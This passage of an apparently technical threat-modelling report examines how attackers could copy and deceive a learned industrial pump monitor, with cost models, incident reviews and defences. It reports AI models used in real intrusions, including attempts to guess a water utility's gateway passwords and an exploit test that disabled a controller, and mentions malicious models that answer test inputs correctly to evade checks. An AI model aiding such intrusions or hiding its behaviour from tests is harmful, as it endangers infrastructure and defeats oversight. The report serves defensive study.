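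Another piece of malware, fast16, has core components dating from 2005. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes how it corrupted the results of engineering simulations, with triggers specific to nuclear weapons research. Engineers got wrong answers with no sign of a fault. Someone deceiving a pump monitor would likewise want it to give wrong results in a few chosen conditions and behave normally the rest of the time.

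A more recent campaign came closer to copying a device. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been connecting to exposed PLCs with the manufacturers' configuration software. Help Net Security reports that the FBI found the group had copied project files from the PLCs and changed the data on operators' screens. An attacker could use such files to rebuild a PLC on a bench, but there is no report that this group did so or that any of the PLCs ran a trained model.

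Outside industry, attackers have deceived learned models for money. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They apparently did not need to copy the model.

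In another case, an outside party copied a spam filter made by Proofpoint. They trained the copy on information the filter left in emails, then used it to get past the original. They told the company about the flaw. Raff and colleagues point out that other parts of the detection system still worked.

| Case | Setting | Inputs or readings falsified | Learned model copied | Learned model deceived |
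|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Uranium enrichment | Yes | No | No |
| Exposed US controllers, 2026 | Water, energy and government sites | Yes, on operators' screens | No, but controller files copied | No |
| Tax-office fraud | Face recognition | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Proofpoint | Email filter, flaw disclosed to the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wyze cameras | Home security, research by HiddenLayer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but inconsistently |

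Public evidence is scarcest for captured industrial devices. An attacker who buys a monitor to take it apart has no reason to tell anyone, and the seller sees an ordinary sale. A successful deception could also go unrecognised. If a pump breaks without warning, its owner may blame wear or a poor monitor and never look for an attacker.

### The case for easier attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) mainly argue that attackers tend to choose the easiest method that works. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by deceptive inputs designed with gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect a model's output.

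They also studied about 9,000 phishing web pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks that were decades old. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

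Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a gradient-based attack on a network intrusion detector, but it relies on their 2023 work and adds no new search for incidents.

An attacker with access to a plant's network can often cause damage without involving a model. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder took manual control of refrigeration valves and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Similarly, an attacker who can stand beside the pump long enough to shake it in a calculated pattern could loosen the accelerometer instead.

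Many controllers are also easy to find. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 internet-exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. About 70 percent were on consumer and mobile networks, where researchers often can't identify the owners to warn them. The count excludes hosts that Censys later judged unlikely to be real industrial devices, but it doesn't show how many of the rest were insecure or ran AI. When Censys released the full report in October, Geller wrote in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (2026) that hacking campaigns and warnings about security flaws had done little to reduce the exposure.

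Attackers used this kind of access in July 2026, without needing a copied model. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that they targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota and briefly shut down one city's well and treatment plant. In the wider campaign, attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, which forced some utilities to operate manually for long periods and led to boil-water notices.

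Even low-effort attacks fail when the attacker doesn't understand the process. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had not finished the parts meant to change the treatment process. An attacker who wants to deceive a plant's model needs process knowledge as well as skill in machine learning. They may also have to wait until the pump develops a fault, because hiding faults does no harm before then.

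### How rare can attacks be before defence stops paying?

Raff and colleagues turn the sceptical argument into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and training it to resist attack lowers its accuracy by $z$. Attackers manipulate a share $p$ of its inputs, and an error they cause costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. If every attack deceives the ordinary model, and the resistant model makes no more errors on manipulated inputs than on others, then the resistant model is the better choice when

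$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this becomes $z < pA$. For a model with 95 percent accuracy that receives one manipulated input in a hundred, an accuracy loss below 0.95 percentage points would then be acceptable.

For the pump monitor, one manipulated window in a million would be about one a month. If a fault hidden by an attacker costs the same as an ordinary error, the operator should accept almost no loss of accuracy to prevent it. If it costs 10,000 times as much, the acceptable loss rises to 0.94 percentage points. The result depends heavily on $p$ and $k$, and a plant that has never detected such an attack can only guess at $p$.

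The calculation leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say that training a resistant model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, which is a serious burden for a large model but less so for a network with 80,000 weights.

### When copying a model pays

The sceptical case is weaker for edge devices than for models on a company's own servers. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that attackers can't see inside an intrusion detector and that outsiders can't query it. An attacker who can test a second pump monitor on a bench may face neither limit. Raff and colleagues make an exception for this situation, and consider resistant models most useful after a data theft or when a company gives users a product they can take apart.

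Their example is the antivirus program Cylance. People extracted its list of trusted files, then added text from those files to malware so that the program classified it as harmless. They found this weakness by examining the product and didn't need gradients.

An attacker can also search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This method is well suited to a private test bench.

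Copying becomes cheaper per target when many sites use identical devices. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of copying the model and designing an attack, $N$ the number of target sites, $v$ the extra cost at each site and $s$ the chance of success there. If a cruder attack costs $c$ per site and succeeds with probability $r$, copying costs less per success when

$$\frac{F/N+v}{s} < \frac{c}{r}.$$

Suppose copying a model costs $60,000 plus $2,000 per site, a cruder attack costs $5,000 per site, and both work half the time. Copying then costs less per successful attack if there are more than 20 sites. If copying works only a quarter of the time, while the cruder attack still works half the time, that threshold rises to 120 sites. The attacker's costs therefore depend heavily on whether an attack developed on one device works on others, so giving each device a different model could discourage an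 attack without making it impossible.

A model may also be worth stealing for its own sake. Raff and colleagues doubt this, because a thief could often build a competing model instead, and one who relied on copying would always be behind the original. They discuss an experiment that copied a translation service for one pair of languages, and note that copying every pair would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times. An industrial monitor usually does only one job, so a single copy could be enough. Its maker may also have spent years collecting recordings of real faults, which a rival can't quickly reproduce.

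The other reason to copy a model is stealth. Staff notice when someone locks them out of a controller, and they can disconnect it and run the plant by hand. They get no such warning when a monitor misses wear for months. An attacker who wants publicity or a quick ransom gains nothing from stealth, but one who wants damage to look like an ordinary breakdown might value it highly.

### AI as the attacker's tool

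AI is making some attacks on plants easier, but the 2026 evidence is of attackers using AI, not of attacks on AI inside a plant. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who search for exposed controllers and use AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies believe the attackers are testing their methods and preparing for later disruption.

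The August advisory doesn't identify the attackers, name a damaged plant or measure how much work AI saved. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) describes a link to the attacks on US water systems, which are suspected to be Iranian in origin, as likely, but the agencies don't make that connection in their description of the threat. Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. AI seems to have helped the attackers exploit known weaknesses faster and with less expertise.

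Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government bodies with help from Claude and GPT-4.1. At Monterrey's water utility, the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the industrial network as important. Claude then tried to guess the gateway's passwords but failed. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway.

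In a test published in September 2026, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a working attack from one PLC to a similar model. Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to correct false leads and help analyse the controller's software. The last stage alone took 8.5 hours of sessions and $535.74 in AI fees, excluding the researcher's pay. When Forescout tried to extend the attack, Claude's code permanently disabled the controller.

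Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which the headline of Jones (2026), *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes as frontier AI. Forescout's own examples of frontier models are Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Stronger models might need less help.

AI can also supply the skill to plan an attack. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three that Frenos regarded as frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32 percent. The models didn't carry out the attacks, so the results don't show how many plans would have worked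 at a real plant.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance kept rising as the models used more computation, with no sign of levelling off.

None of these tests involved copying or deceiving a plant's model. However, Claude's work for Forescout, analysing a device's software without its source code, resembles the search for a model file and its preprocessing. If AI cut the one-off cost in the earlier example from $60,000 to $15,000, copying would be cheaper above 5 sites instead of 20. But AI could also make crude attacks cheaper. If their cost fell from $5,000 to $2,000 per site, copying would never be cheaper, however many sites used the device. Even with AI, an attacker would still need to obtain a monitor and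 reach the real pump with the finished input.

### A competitor, a criminal group and a state

The next table compares three attackers who might copy an industrial model. The entries are judgements based on the incidents and experiments above, because nobody has measured these costs for real attackers.

| | Competitor | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely access | Buys the product; rarely has access to a customer's plant | Stolen passwords, exposed controllers, bribed staff | Network intrusion, suppliers, agents on site, purchased devices |
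| Cost it would accept | Less than the cost of developing its own model | Low, with a quick return | High, including laboratory work and months of preparation |
| Need for stealth | High, to avoid a lawsuit | Low for extortion, high for continuing fraud | High for covert sabotage, low for a show of force |
| Payoff | The model's capabilities | Ransom or fraudulent payments | Intelligence, disruption or hidden damage |
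| Most likely to | Copy the model without deceiving a plant | Use a cruder attack | Use a cruder attack first, but complete the whole sequence for a valuable target |

A competitor may be able to copy a product's behaviour without attacking it. In 2011, Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results by tracking what users searched for. Microsoft denied this. A maker of pump monitors could similarly run a rival's product beside its own and record its answers. Deceiving the rival's monitor at a customer's plant would add legal risk for little gain.

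A model becomes attractive to criminals when its answer releases money. The face-recognition fraud worked because passing the check let the criminals submit invoices. An industrial equivalent might be a camera that approves deliveries for payment, since a supplier could profit from every substandard part the camera accepts. A criminal group would probably earn more by locking a plant's operators out and demanding a ransom than by deceiving a pump monitor.

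States can be patient enough to carry out the full sequence. ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that one threat group, KAMACITE, spent 2025 mapping control loops across US infrastructure. A state might also obtain the original model by breaking into its manufacturer. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that compromising one supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of plants. An attacker who can alter the manufacturer's updates could replace the model on every monitor, and would then not need to deceive it through its sensors.

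## What do industrial threat models leave out, and how can they be extended?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could get in and what damage they could do. Those that plants use today already include falsified readings and altered alarm settings, but they mostly cover attackers who come in over a network or take over a device. They have no obvious category for someone who practises on a second-hand monitor and then shakes the real pump to deceive its monitor. Catalogues of attacks on AI include that kind of practice, but not the damage to the machine that can follow.

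### Zones, conduits and security levels

Many plants start from IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. An operator first divides the plant into zones, which Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* describes as groups of assets that belong together physically or by function and need the same security. Every asset must be in a zone, and the communication channels between zones are called conduits. The pump's monitor and PLC might form one zone and the maintenance-planning software another, with a firewall on the conduit between them.

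According to Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, an initial risk assessment helps the operator draw the zones and conduits, and a detailed one sets a target security level and the countermeasures. The series doesn't prescribe a method for either assessment, so an operator can add attacks on learned models and still follow it.

Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* describes the security levels as qualitative. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by people with simple means and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 protect against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive resources at level 4.

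A copied model complicates this scale because one person can prepare the attack and another can carry it out. Extracting the model and finding a vibration that deceives it might take the resources of a level 4 attacker, but holding a device that produces the vibration against the pump might take no more skill than level 2 assumes. An operator who sets the pump's target level based on who could get near it would underestimate the attack.

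The requirements for individual products in Part 4-2 of IEC 62443 are derived from the system requirements in Part 3-3. The product requirements include several protections for a stored model, such as control of diagnostic ports, startup software checks and tamper resistance. Part 3-3 also requires a control system to validate the format and content of its process inputs. This should stop a reading that is malformed or out of range, but a disturbed vibration signal can have the right format and believable values.

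### False readings in existing threat catalogues

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to OT security, last revised in 2023. The possible incidents it lists include unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds and inaccurate information sent to operators that hides an attacker's changes or provokes a harmful response.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK for ICS (industrial control systems). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 78 techniques and 18 types of asset in the October version. Several techniques match parts of an attack on the pump monitor, such as monitoring the process, uploading a controller's program to study it, changing alarm settings, and manipulating what operators see.

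MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) covers falsified readings directly. Its example is the attack on the sewage system at Maroochy, Australia, where the attacker sent false data and instructions by radio to pumping stations and the central computer. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) dates the attack to 2000 and identifies the attacker as a former employee. The attack released a million litres of raw sewage.

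All five countermeasures that MITRE recommends control which devices can communicate or what messages they can send. They include digital signatures, network segmentation and lists of approved devices. None would stop a false vibration reading, because it comes from an approved sensor.

One of the detection methods comes closer because it compares a device's reading with an independent measurement, but it flags a disagreement only when the device's hardware address is also wrong. An attacker who shakes the pump doesn't change the address. To detect this attacker, a plant would have to investigate disagreements even when the address is correct, and would then get more false alarms from worn or badly calibrated sensors.

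MITRE's July 2026 list of ICS techniques included none aimed at a learned model. The October update added AI-focused techniques to the separate catalogue for office networks. Its new ICS techniques concern running malicious code and controlling compromised systems.

### Attacks on AI, without the plant

MITRE describes attacks on AI in another catalogue, ATLAS. The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* (2026) includes a technique called Verify Attack, in which an attacker tests an input on an offline copy of a model. According to the entry, the attacker may test the input once, then use it against many edge devices running the same model. They may also test it digitally and present it physically later. These are the main steps of the attack on the pump monitor.

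The table matches each step with the two catalogues. MITRE rates a technique "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident, and "demonstrated" if someone has shown that it works on a realistic system. The ratings cover AI systems of every kind, so a "realized" rating doesn't show that anyone has used the technique in a plant.

| Step against the pump | ATT&CK for ICS | ATLAS | ATLAS rating |
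|---|---|---|---|
| Record readings | Monitor Process State | AI Artifact Collection | Realized |
| Copy the model by querying it | No equivalent | Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Test the attack on a copy | No equivalent | Verify Attack | Demonstrated |
| Change what the sensor measures | No equivalent | Physical Environment Access | Demonstrated |
| Make the model miss a fault | Manipulation of View, if operators rely on the model | Evade AI Model | Realized |
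| Damage the pump | Damage to Property | External Harms | Realized |

The last row shows where ATLAS is too general for a plant. ATLAS divides external harms into financial, reputational, societal and user harm, and theft of intellectual property. A broken pump would count as financial harm, but an engineer also needs to know how long the pump can cavitate before it fails and what happens downstream when it stops.

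NIST also has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists the taxonomy's main categories as evasion, poisoning (corrupting a model or its training data), privacy attacks and abuse. NIST treats model extraction as a privacy attack. A plant can use the taxonomy to name an attack and identify what the attacker must know, but not to judge whether a false vibration signal would contradict the pump's pressure gauge.

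Recent work on ATLAS has also concentrated on AI agents and language models. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and highlights expanded coverage of these systems. A plant that uses small sensor models therefore has to combine the catalogues and add the physical details itself.

### Listing the model, its settings and its answers as assets

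An equipment inventory might list the pump monitor as one vibration sensor, but an attacker could target the network's weights, the preprocessing constants, the alarm threshold or the manufacturer's fault recordings it contains. The inventory should list each of these separately, with its version, its owner and the location of every copy. Otherwise, an attacker could silence many alarms by raising the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, and the model file would still pass its integrity check.

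Ownership matters because the losses from an attack fall on different companies. The manufacturer, which controls the debug port, loses most if someone steals the model. The operator, which controls the room, loses most if the pump breaks. If each assesses only its own losses, both may overlook a theft at one site that leads to damage at another. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners tell operators to agree on responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator.

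The model's answers are also an asset, because an attacker can use them to train a surrogate. The same guidance advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, so they can investigate its behaviour later. For the pump monitor, such a log would gain more than 12 million labelled examples a year. An attacker who stole it could train a surrogate without watching an alarm lamp or querying the model.

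The plant should still keep the log, since it may be the only evidence of an attack, but should protect it as carefully as the model. It could also store the readings and the results under separate passwords, because a maintenance contractor who needs the alarm history may not need all the raw readings.

### Adding physical paths to the network map

An attacker who shakes the pump's housing feeds false vibration to the pump monitor through its accelerometer, and the monitor then sends incorrect output through every approved conduit. A map of zones and conduits leaves out this attack because it only shows routes to the monitor that cross a boundary, and shaking the housing crosses none.

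Each sensor on the map therefore needs its own entry point that records which physical signals can affect it, the distance from which they work, and who can get that close. Sound can disturb some sensors from several metres away, so the relevant area may include a corridor or the far side of a fence. Devices in separate zones may also share an earth wire that carries interference, as in the *PowerRadio* experiments, so the operator needs the electrical drawings as well as the network diagram.

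Better authentication doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving a model through its sensors. Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that a compromised sensor can correctly sign false data. They recommend keys derived from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip, which are very hard to copy. Such a key shows which sensor sent a reading, but not what caused the reading.

### Counting identical devices as one exposure

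Suppose a company has 40 pump monitors, each with a 1 percent chance per year of missing a fault because of an attack. If the attacks are independent, the company can expect 0.4 affected monitors a year, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is practically zero. If all 40 run the same model and one input deceives them all, the expected number is still 0.4, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 40 miss a fault together.

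A risk register that scores each monitor separately would give the same result in both cases. The operator should therefore add an entry for the shared model and estimate the damage if every copy fails at once. The manufacturer's version of this entry should include monitors at other companies, since an attacker can capture a unit anywhere. The same reasoning applies to shared passwords, firmware and update keys.

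### Treating a learned detector as a safeguard that can fail

Safety engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying how often a dangerous condition arises by the chance that each safeguard fails:

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2.$$

Suppose the pump reaches a dangerous pressure once in ten years ($f_0=0.1$), the monitor misses 5 percent of such events ($p_1=0.05$), and a mechanical relief valve fails 1 percent of the time ($p_2=0.01$). The expected frequency of an accident is then 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years.

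The 5 percent comes from tests on ordinary faults. An attacker who can reliably deceive the monitor raises $p_1$ to 1, and the accident rate rises twentyfold, to once in 1,000 years. If the attacker can also cause the overpressure, its normal frequency no longer applies either, and the relief valve is the only protection left, so each attempt has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the plant had replaced the relief valve with an automatic shutdown that uses the same accelerometer, one false vibration could have defeated both safeguards. For each learned detector, the threat model should state which safeguards would still work if an attacker controlled the detector's output.

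### Telling drift from attack

A model can become less accurate without an attack. CISA calls this model drift, when new data no longer resemble the training data, for example after a change in the production process. The pump might start to move a thicker liquid, its rubber sleeve might wear, or the accelerometer's mounting might loosen. Like an attack, any of these could make the monitor miss faults or raise false alarms.

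Drift can also help an attacker. Malikussaid and Sutiyo warn that an outdated model may no longer flag an attack as abnormal, and that an attacker can change a reading over several hours so that each value looks normal by itself.

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, and the guidance from CISA recommends regular updates of this kind. But if an attacker has manipulated the data, retraining may teach the model that the false readings are normal. Maintenance staff should therefore set the recent data aside and look for the cause first. They can make three checks:

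- They can place a trusted portable sensor on the pump. If it disagrees with the monitor's accelerometer, the problem is in the sensor, its mounting or outside interference. If they agree, the vibration is real, although a person could still be causing it.
- They can feed an old recording to the monitor. If its answer has changed, so has the software or a setting.
- They can compare similar pumps. A new liquid should affect every pump on the line, whereas a loose mounting affects one.

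None of these checks is conclusive, but their results can shift the odds. If $E$ is a finding from one check,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{drift}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{attack})}{P(E\mid \text{drift})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{drift})}.$$

Suppose 99 in 100 such problems are drift and one is an attack. Staff discover that the errors occur only when one contractor is on site, a pattern they would expect in 60 percent of attacks but only 2 percent of drift cases. The odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of 23 percent. A second, independent finding that is ten times as likely under attack would raise it to 75 percent. A plant that has never recorded an attack has to guess the starting odds, but the calculation shows why one odd result is rarely enough to identify an attack.

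### Three questions about the pump monitor

Oesch and colleagues propose building a threat model for edge AI around three questions: what attackers can obtain from a single device, how they could use it against other devices, and how defenders can detect and recover from unauthorised changes.

An attacker might obtain a copy of the model, its settings, and any stored passwords from one pump monitor, and use the monitor as a test bench. They could then reuse a deceptive vibration against other monitors that run the same model, or log in to any that share the passwords. Logging in is easier and gives more control, so giving each device its own passwords should come before giving each its own model.

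After a theft, the manufacturer can send a new model to the other monitors, but a battery-powered monitor that rarely connects may run the old model for months. Oesch and colleagues also warn that shutting down a healthy device by mistake can do as much harm as an attack. An operator who disconnects a suspect monitor needs another way to check the pump, such as the old maintenance schedule.

Stealing a device is a different threat from sending it a malicious update through the manufacturer's official channel. The update has a valid signature, and the device reports that it is running approved software. Defenders then have to rely mainly on checking the model's behaviour, for example by submitting test inputs with known answers. However, a malicious model may recognise those inputs and answer them correctly.

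The table applies these questions and the additions above to the pump monitor.

| Asset | Access | Attack | Physical consequence | Existing control | Missing control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, preprocessing and threshold | Bought or stolen monitor | Copy them, or practise on the device | None yet, but prepares attacks on other pumps | Closed debug port, startup checks | Limits on what one captured unit reveals about the rest | Manufacturer's extraction tests, with time, equipment and number of units |
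| Vibration signal | Place near the pump, or shared wiring | Hide cavitation | Wear continues until the pump fails | Locks and fences | Pressure measurement with separate wiring and data path | Share of complete fault episodes hidden on a test pump |
| Monitor's result | Plant network | Replace "cavitation" with "normal" | Same | Signed messages, zones and conduits | Comparison with a measurement outside that zone | Test with falsified results |
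| Alarm threshold | Maintenance laptop or vendor account | Raise the threshold | Late warning or none | Passwords, change records | Regular comparison of each device's setting with the approved one | Audit of installed monitors |
| Log of readings and results | Historian or vendor's cloud service | Train a surrogate | None yet | Encryption, access control | Same protection as the model | Fidelity for each answer of a surrogate trained on the log |
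| Retraining data | Repeated manipulation of readings | Teach the model that a fault is normal | Missed faults on every updated pump | Accuracy test before release | Search for the cause of drift before retraining | Results on old fault recordings, before and after retraining |
| Update channel | Manufacturer's servers | Install a malicious model | Many pumps fail without warning | Signed updates | Trial on a few pumps first | Operator's own fault tests of each release |

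The last column lists what the operator can request or measure to check each concern. For example, the operator can train a surrogate model on its own log. If the surrogate detects alarms almost as well as the monitor does, a thief with the log could probably train one too, so the log needs stronger protection.

### What government guidance covers

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary joint guidance with four principles: operators should understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe responses to failure. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

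The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and software to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. They also warn that an attacker could use sensor data pooled from across a plant to plan a more targeted attack on the process. They prefer systems that push data out of the control network and give the AI no lasting access back into it. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach a PLC through a maintenance model, but the exported data can still reveal how the pump behaves.

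The guidance tells security teams to use ATLAS and to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models. It doesn't discuss model extraction or explain how an attacker might deceive a model through its sensors. The only AI-specific attack in its table of risks is prompt injection, which uses text to override a language model's instructions and has no direct equivalent in a vibration classifier.

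For example, the agencies suggest monitoring a predictive-maintenance model with software that looks for outliers in the predicted downtime. This could detect a broken model or a crude attack, but an attacker who successfully hides a fault makes the prediction look ordinary, so there is no outlier to find. The agencies also recommend that staff check AI outputs against other sensors, including their own senses, which is more useful here.

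Later guidance concentrates on access. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with four other US departments and agencies, applies the principle that no user or device is trusted merely because it is inside the network. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Guidance* (2026) summarises its main advice as network segmentation, layered controls, and continuous access checks based on identity, context and risk. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) adds secure supply chains and an up-to-date view of all assets.

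These measures would make it harder to steal the pump's log, change its threshold or falsify its results on the network, but they wouldn't stop someone from shaking the pump to deceive the model.

### What European law requires

Three EU laws cover different parts of the problem. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with a data connection, which would include the pump monitor. Manufacturers must assess security risks, protect data and settings against unauthorised changes, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't settle whether a vibration pattern that deceives a model counts as a vulnerability.

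From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. This wording is broad enough to include physical signals as well as network intrusions. The regulation also requires independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That rule might cover a monitor that stops a machine to protect people, but it usually would not cover one that only recommends maintenance.

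The AI Act is the most explicit of the three about attacks on models. Makers of high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in some regulated products. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

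An ordinary maintenance monitor may therefore not be covered by the one law that names deceptive inputs, even if a missed fault could destroy an expensive pump. Its buyer can still ask for the evidence in the contract. CISA and its partners advise operators to require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. A buyer could also ask for the results of extraction tests and of physical tests on complete fault episodes.

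## How should an operator combine and test defences?

An operator should assume that someone will eventually copy or deceive a plant's model. Encrypting the model, masking its calculations and shielding its sensors make attacks harder but don't guarantee that they will fail, so the process needs safety equipment that doesn't depend on the model's output. The operator can then test all these defences together on an offline rig with a spare pump, so that a successful attack doesn't damage equipment the plant is using.

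### Safeguards that don't share a sensor

The simplest independent safeguard is a trip, a device that stops a machine when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. A pressure switch on the pump's outlet can cut the motor's power at 12 bar without any software. Shaking the housing may deceive the vibration monitor, but it doesn't lower the pressure at the switch.

Suppose the monitor and a second safeguard each miss 1 dangerous event in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 event in 10,000. But if both read the same accelerometer, they may miss exactly the same events, so the joint rate can be as high as 1 in 100, which is no better than the monitor alone.

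Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Safety engineers often assume that a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's misses has a cause that defeats both. If each misses an event with probability $p$, then approximately

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both safeguards miss, if each misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
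| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1 percent share doubles the risk, but these figures describe ordinary faults. While an attacker is deceiving a shared sensor, both safeguards may miss every event. An operator should therefore look for any sensor, cable, power supply or password whose loss would defeat both.

### Limits on what the model can change

Some models adjust a process as well as monitor it. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating a model's output only as a suggestion and leaving the decision to separate software with fixed rules. The rules specify which actions the model may request, within what range and how often.

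Suppose a model adjusts the pump's speed. The PLC could accept only speeds between 100 and 300 revolutions per minute (rpm), and changes of at most 10 rpm each minute. A deceived model would then need 20 minutes to take the pump from its slowest speed to its fastest, which gives staff some time to notice. The PLC should enforce these rules itself, because an attacker who takes over the edge device could remove them there. The rules also shouldn't depend on a reading the attacker can falsify, for example by allowing higher speeds whenever the vibration looks normal.

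Microsoft acknowledges that an action within the limits can still do damage. Running the pump at its highest permitted speed for a month, for example, might wear out the rubber sleeve. For irreversible or high-consequence actions, Microsoft recommends independent approval, an interlock that blocks the action until a separate condition is met, or a design that fails safely.

Limits on actions don't help when the harmful answer is "normal", because the plant then does nothing. The operator can instead limit how long it relies on that answer. The monitor could bring an inspection forward but never postpone it past a fixed date. If a technician checks the pump with a portable sensor every 30 days and recognises the fault, an attacker can hide it for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average if faults start at random times.

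### Conventional control and human confirmation

In their guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds for abandoning an AI system and to provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. For the pump, this could mean returning to the old maintenance schedule and a simple vibration limit on a separate sensor. Incident plans should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the model.

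An attacker may trigger the fallback by causing false alarms until staff switch the monitor off. The pump must therefore be safe to run without the monitor. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need for manual operation, so a plant should practise switching to manual operation as well as document the procedure.

Whether a person can confirm the model's answer depends on the time available. Confirmation helps only if

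$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

A technician has time to check the pump if cavitation takes days to cause serious wear, but if someone closes the outlet valve, the pressure can pass its limit within seconds, so the trip has to act without waiting for a person. The guidance advises particular caution with models that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

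The person checking a result also needs separate information. An operator who confirms a "normal" result by looking at a graph of the same vibration is still relying on the same sensor, so a pressure gauge gives a better check.

Too many false alarms would make confirmation useless. At one recording every 15 seconds, the pump model's 3.9 percent false-alarm rate for overpressure would produce about 220 false alarms a day if each flagged recording set off an alarm. Staff would soon stop investigating, so an attacker would have little need to hide a real fault.

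### What each device may run

A company with many monitors needs to know which software each one is running. Oesch and colleagues recommend a manifest, or approved list, for each device, which also states the versions the device may run. Limiting versions matters because an old update still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw.

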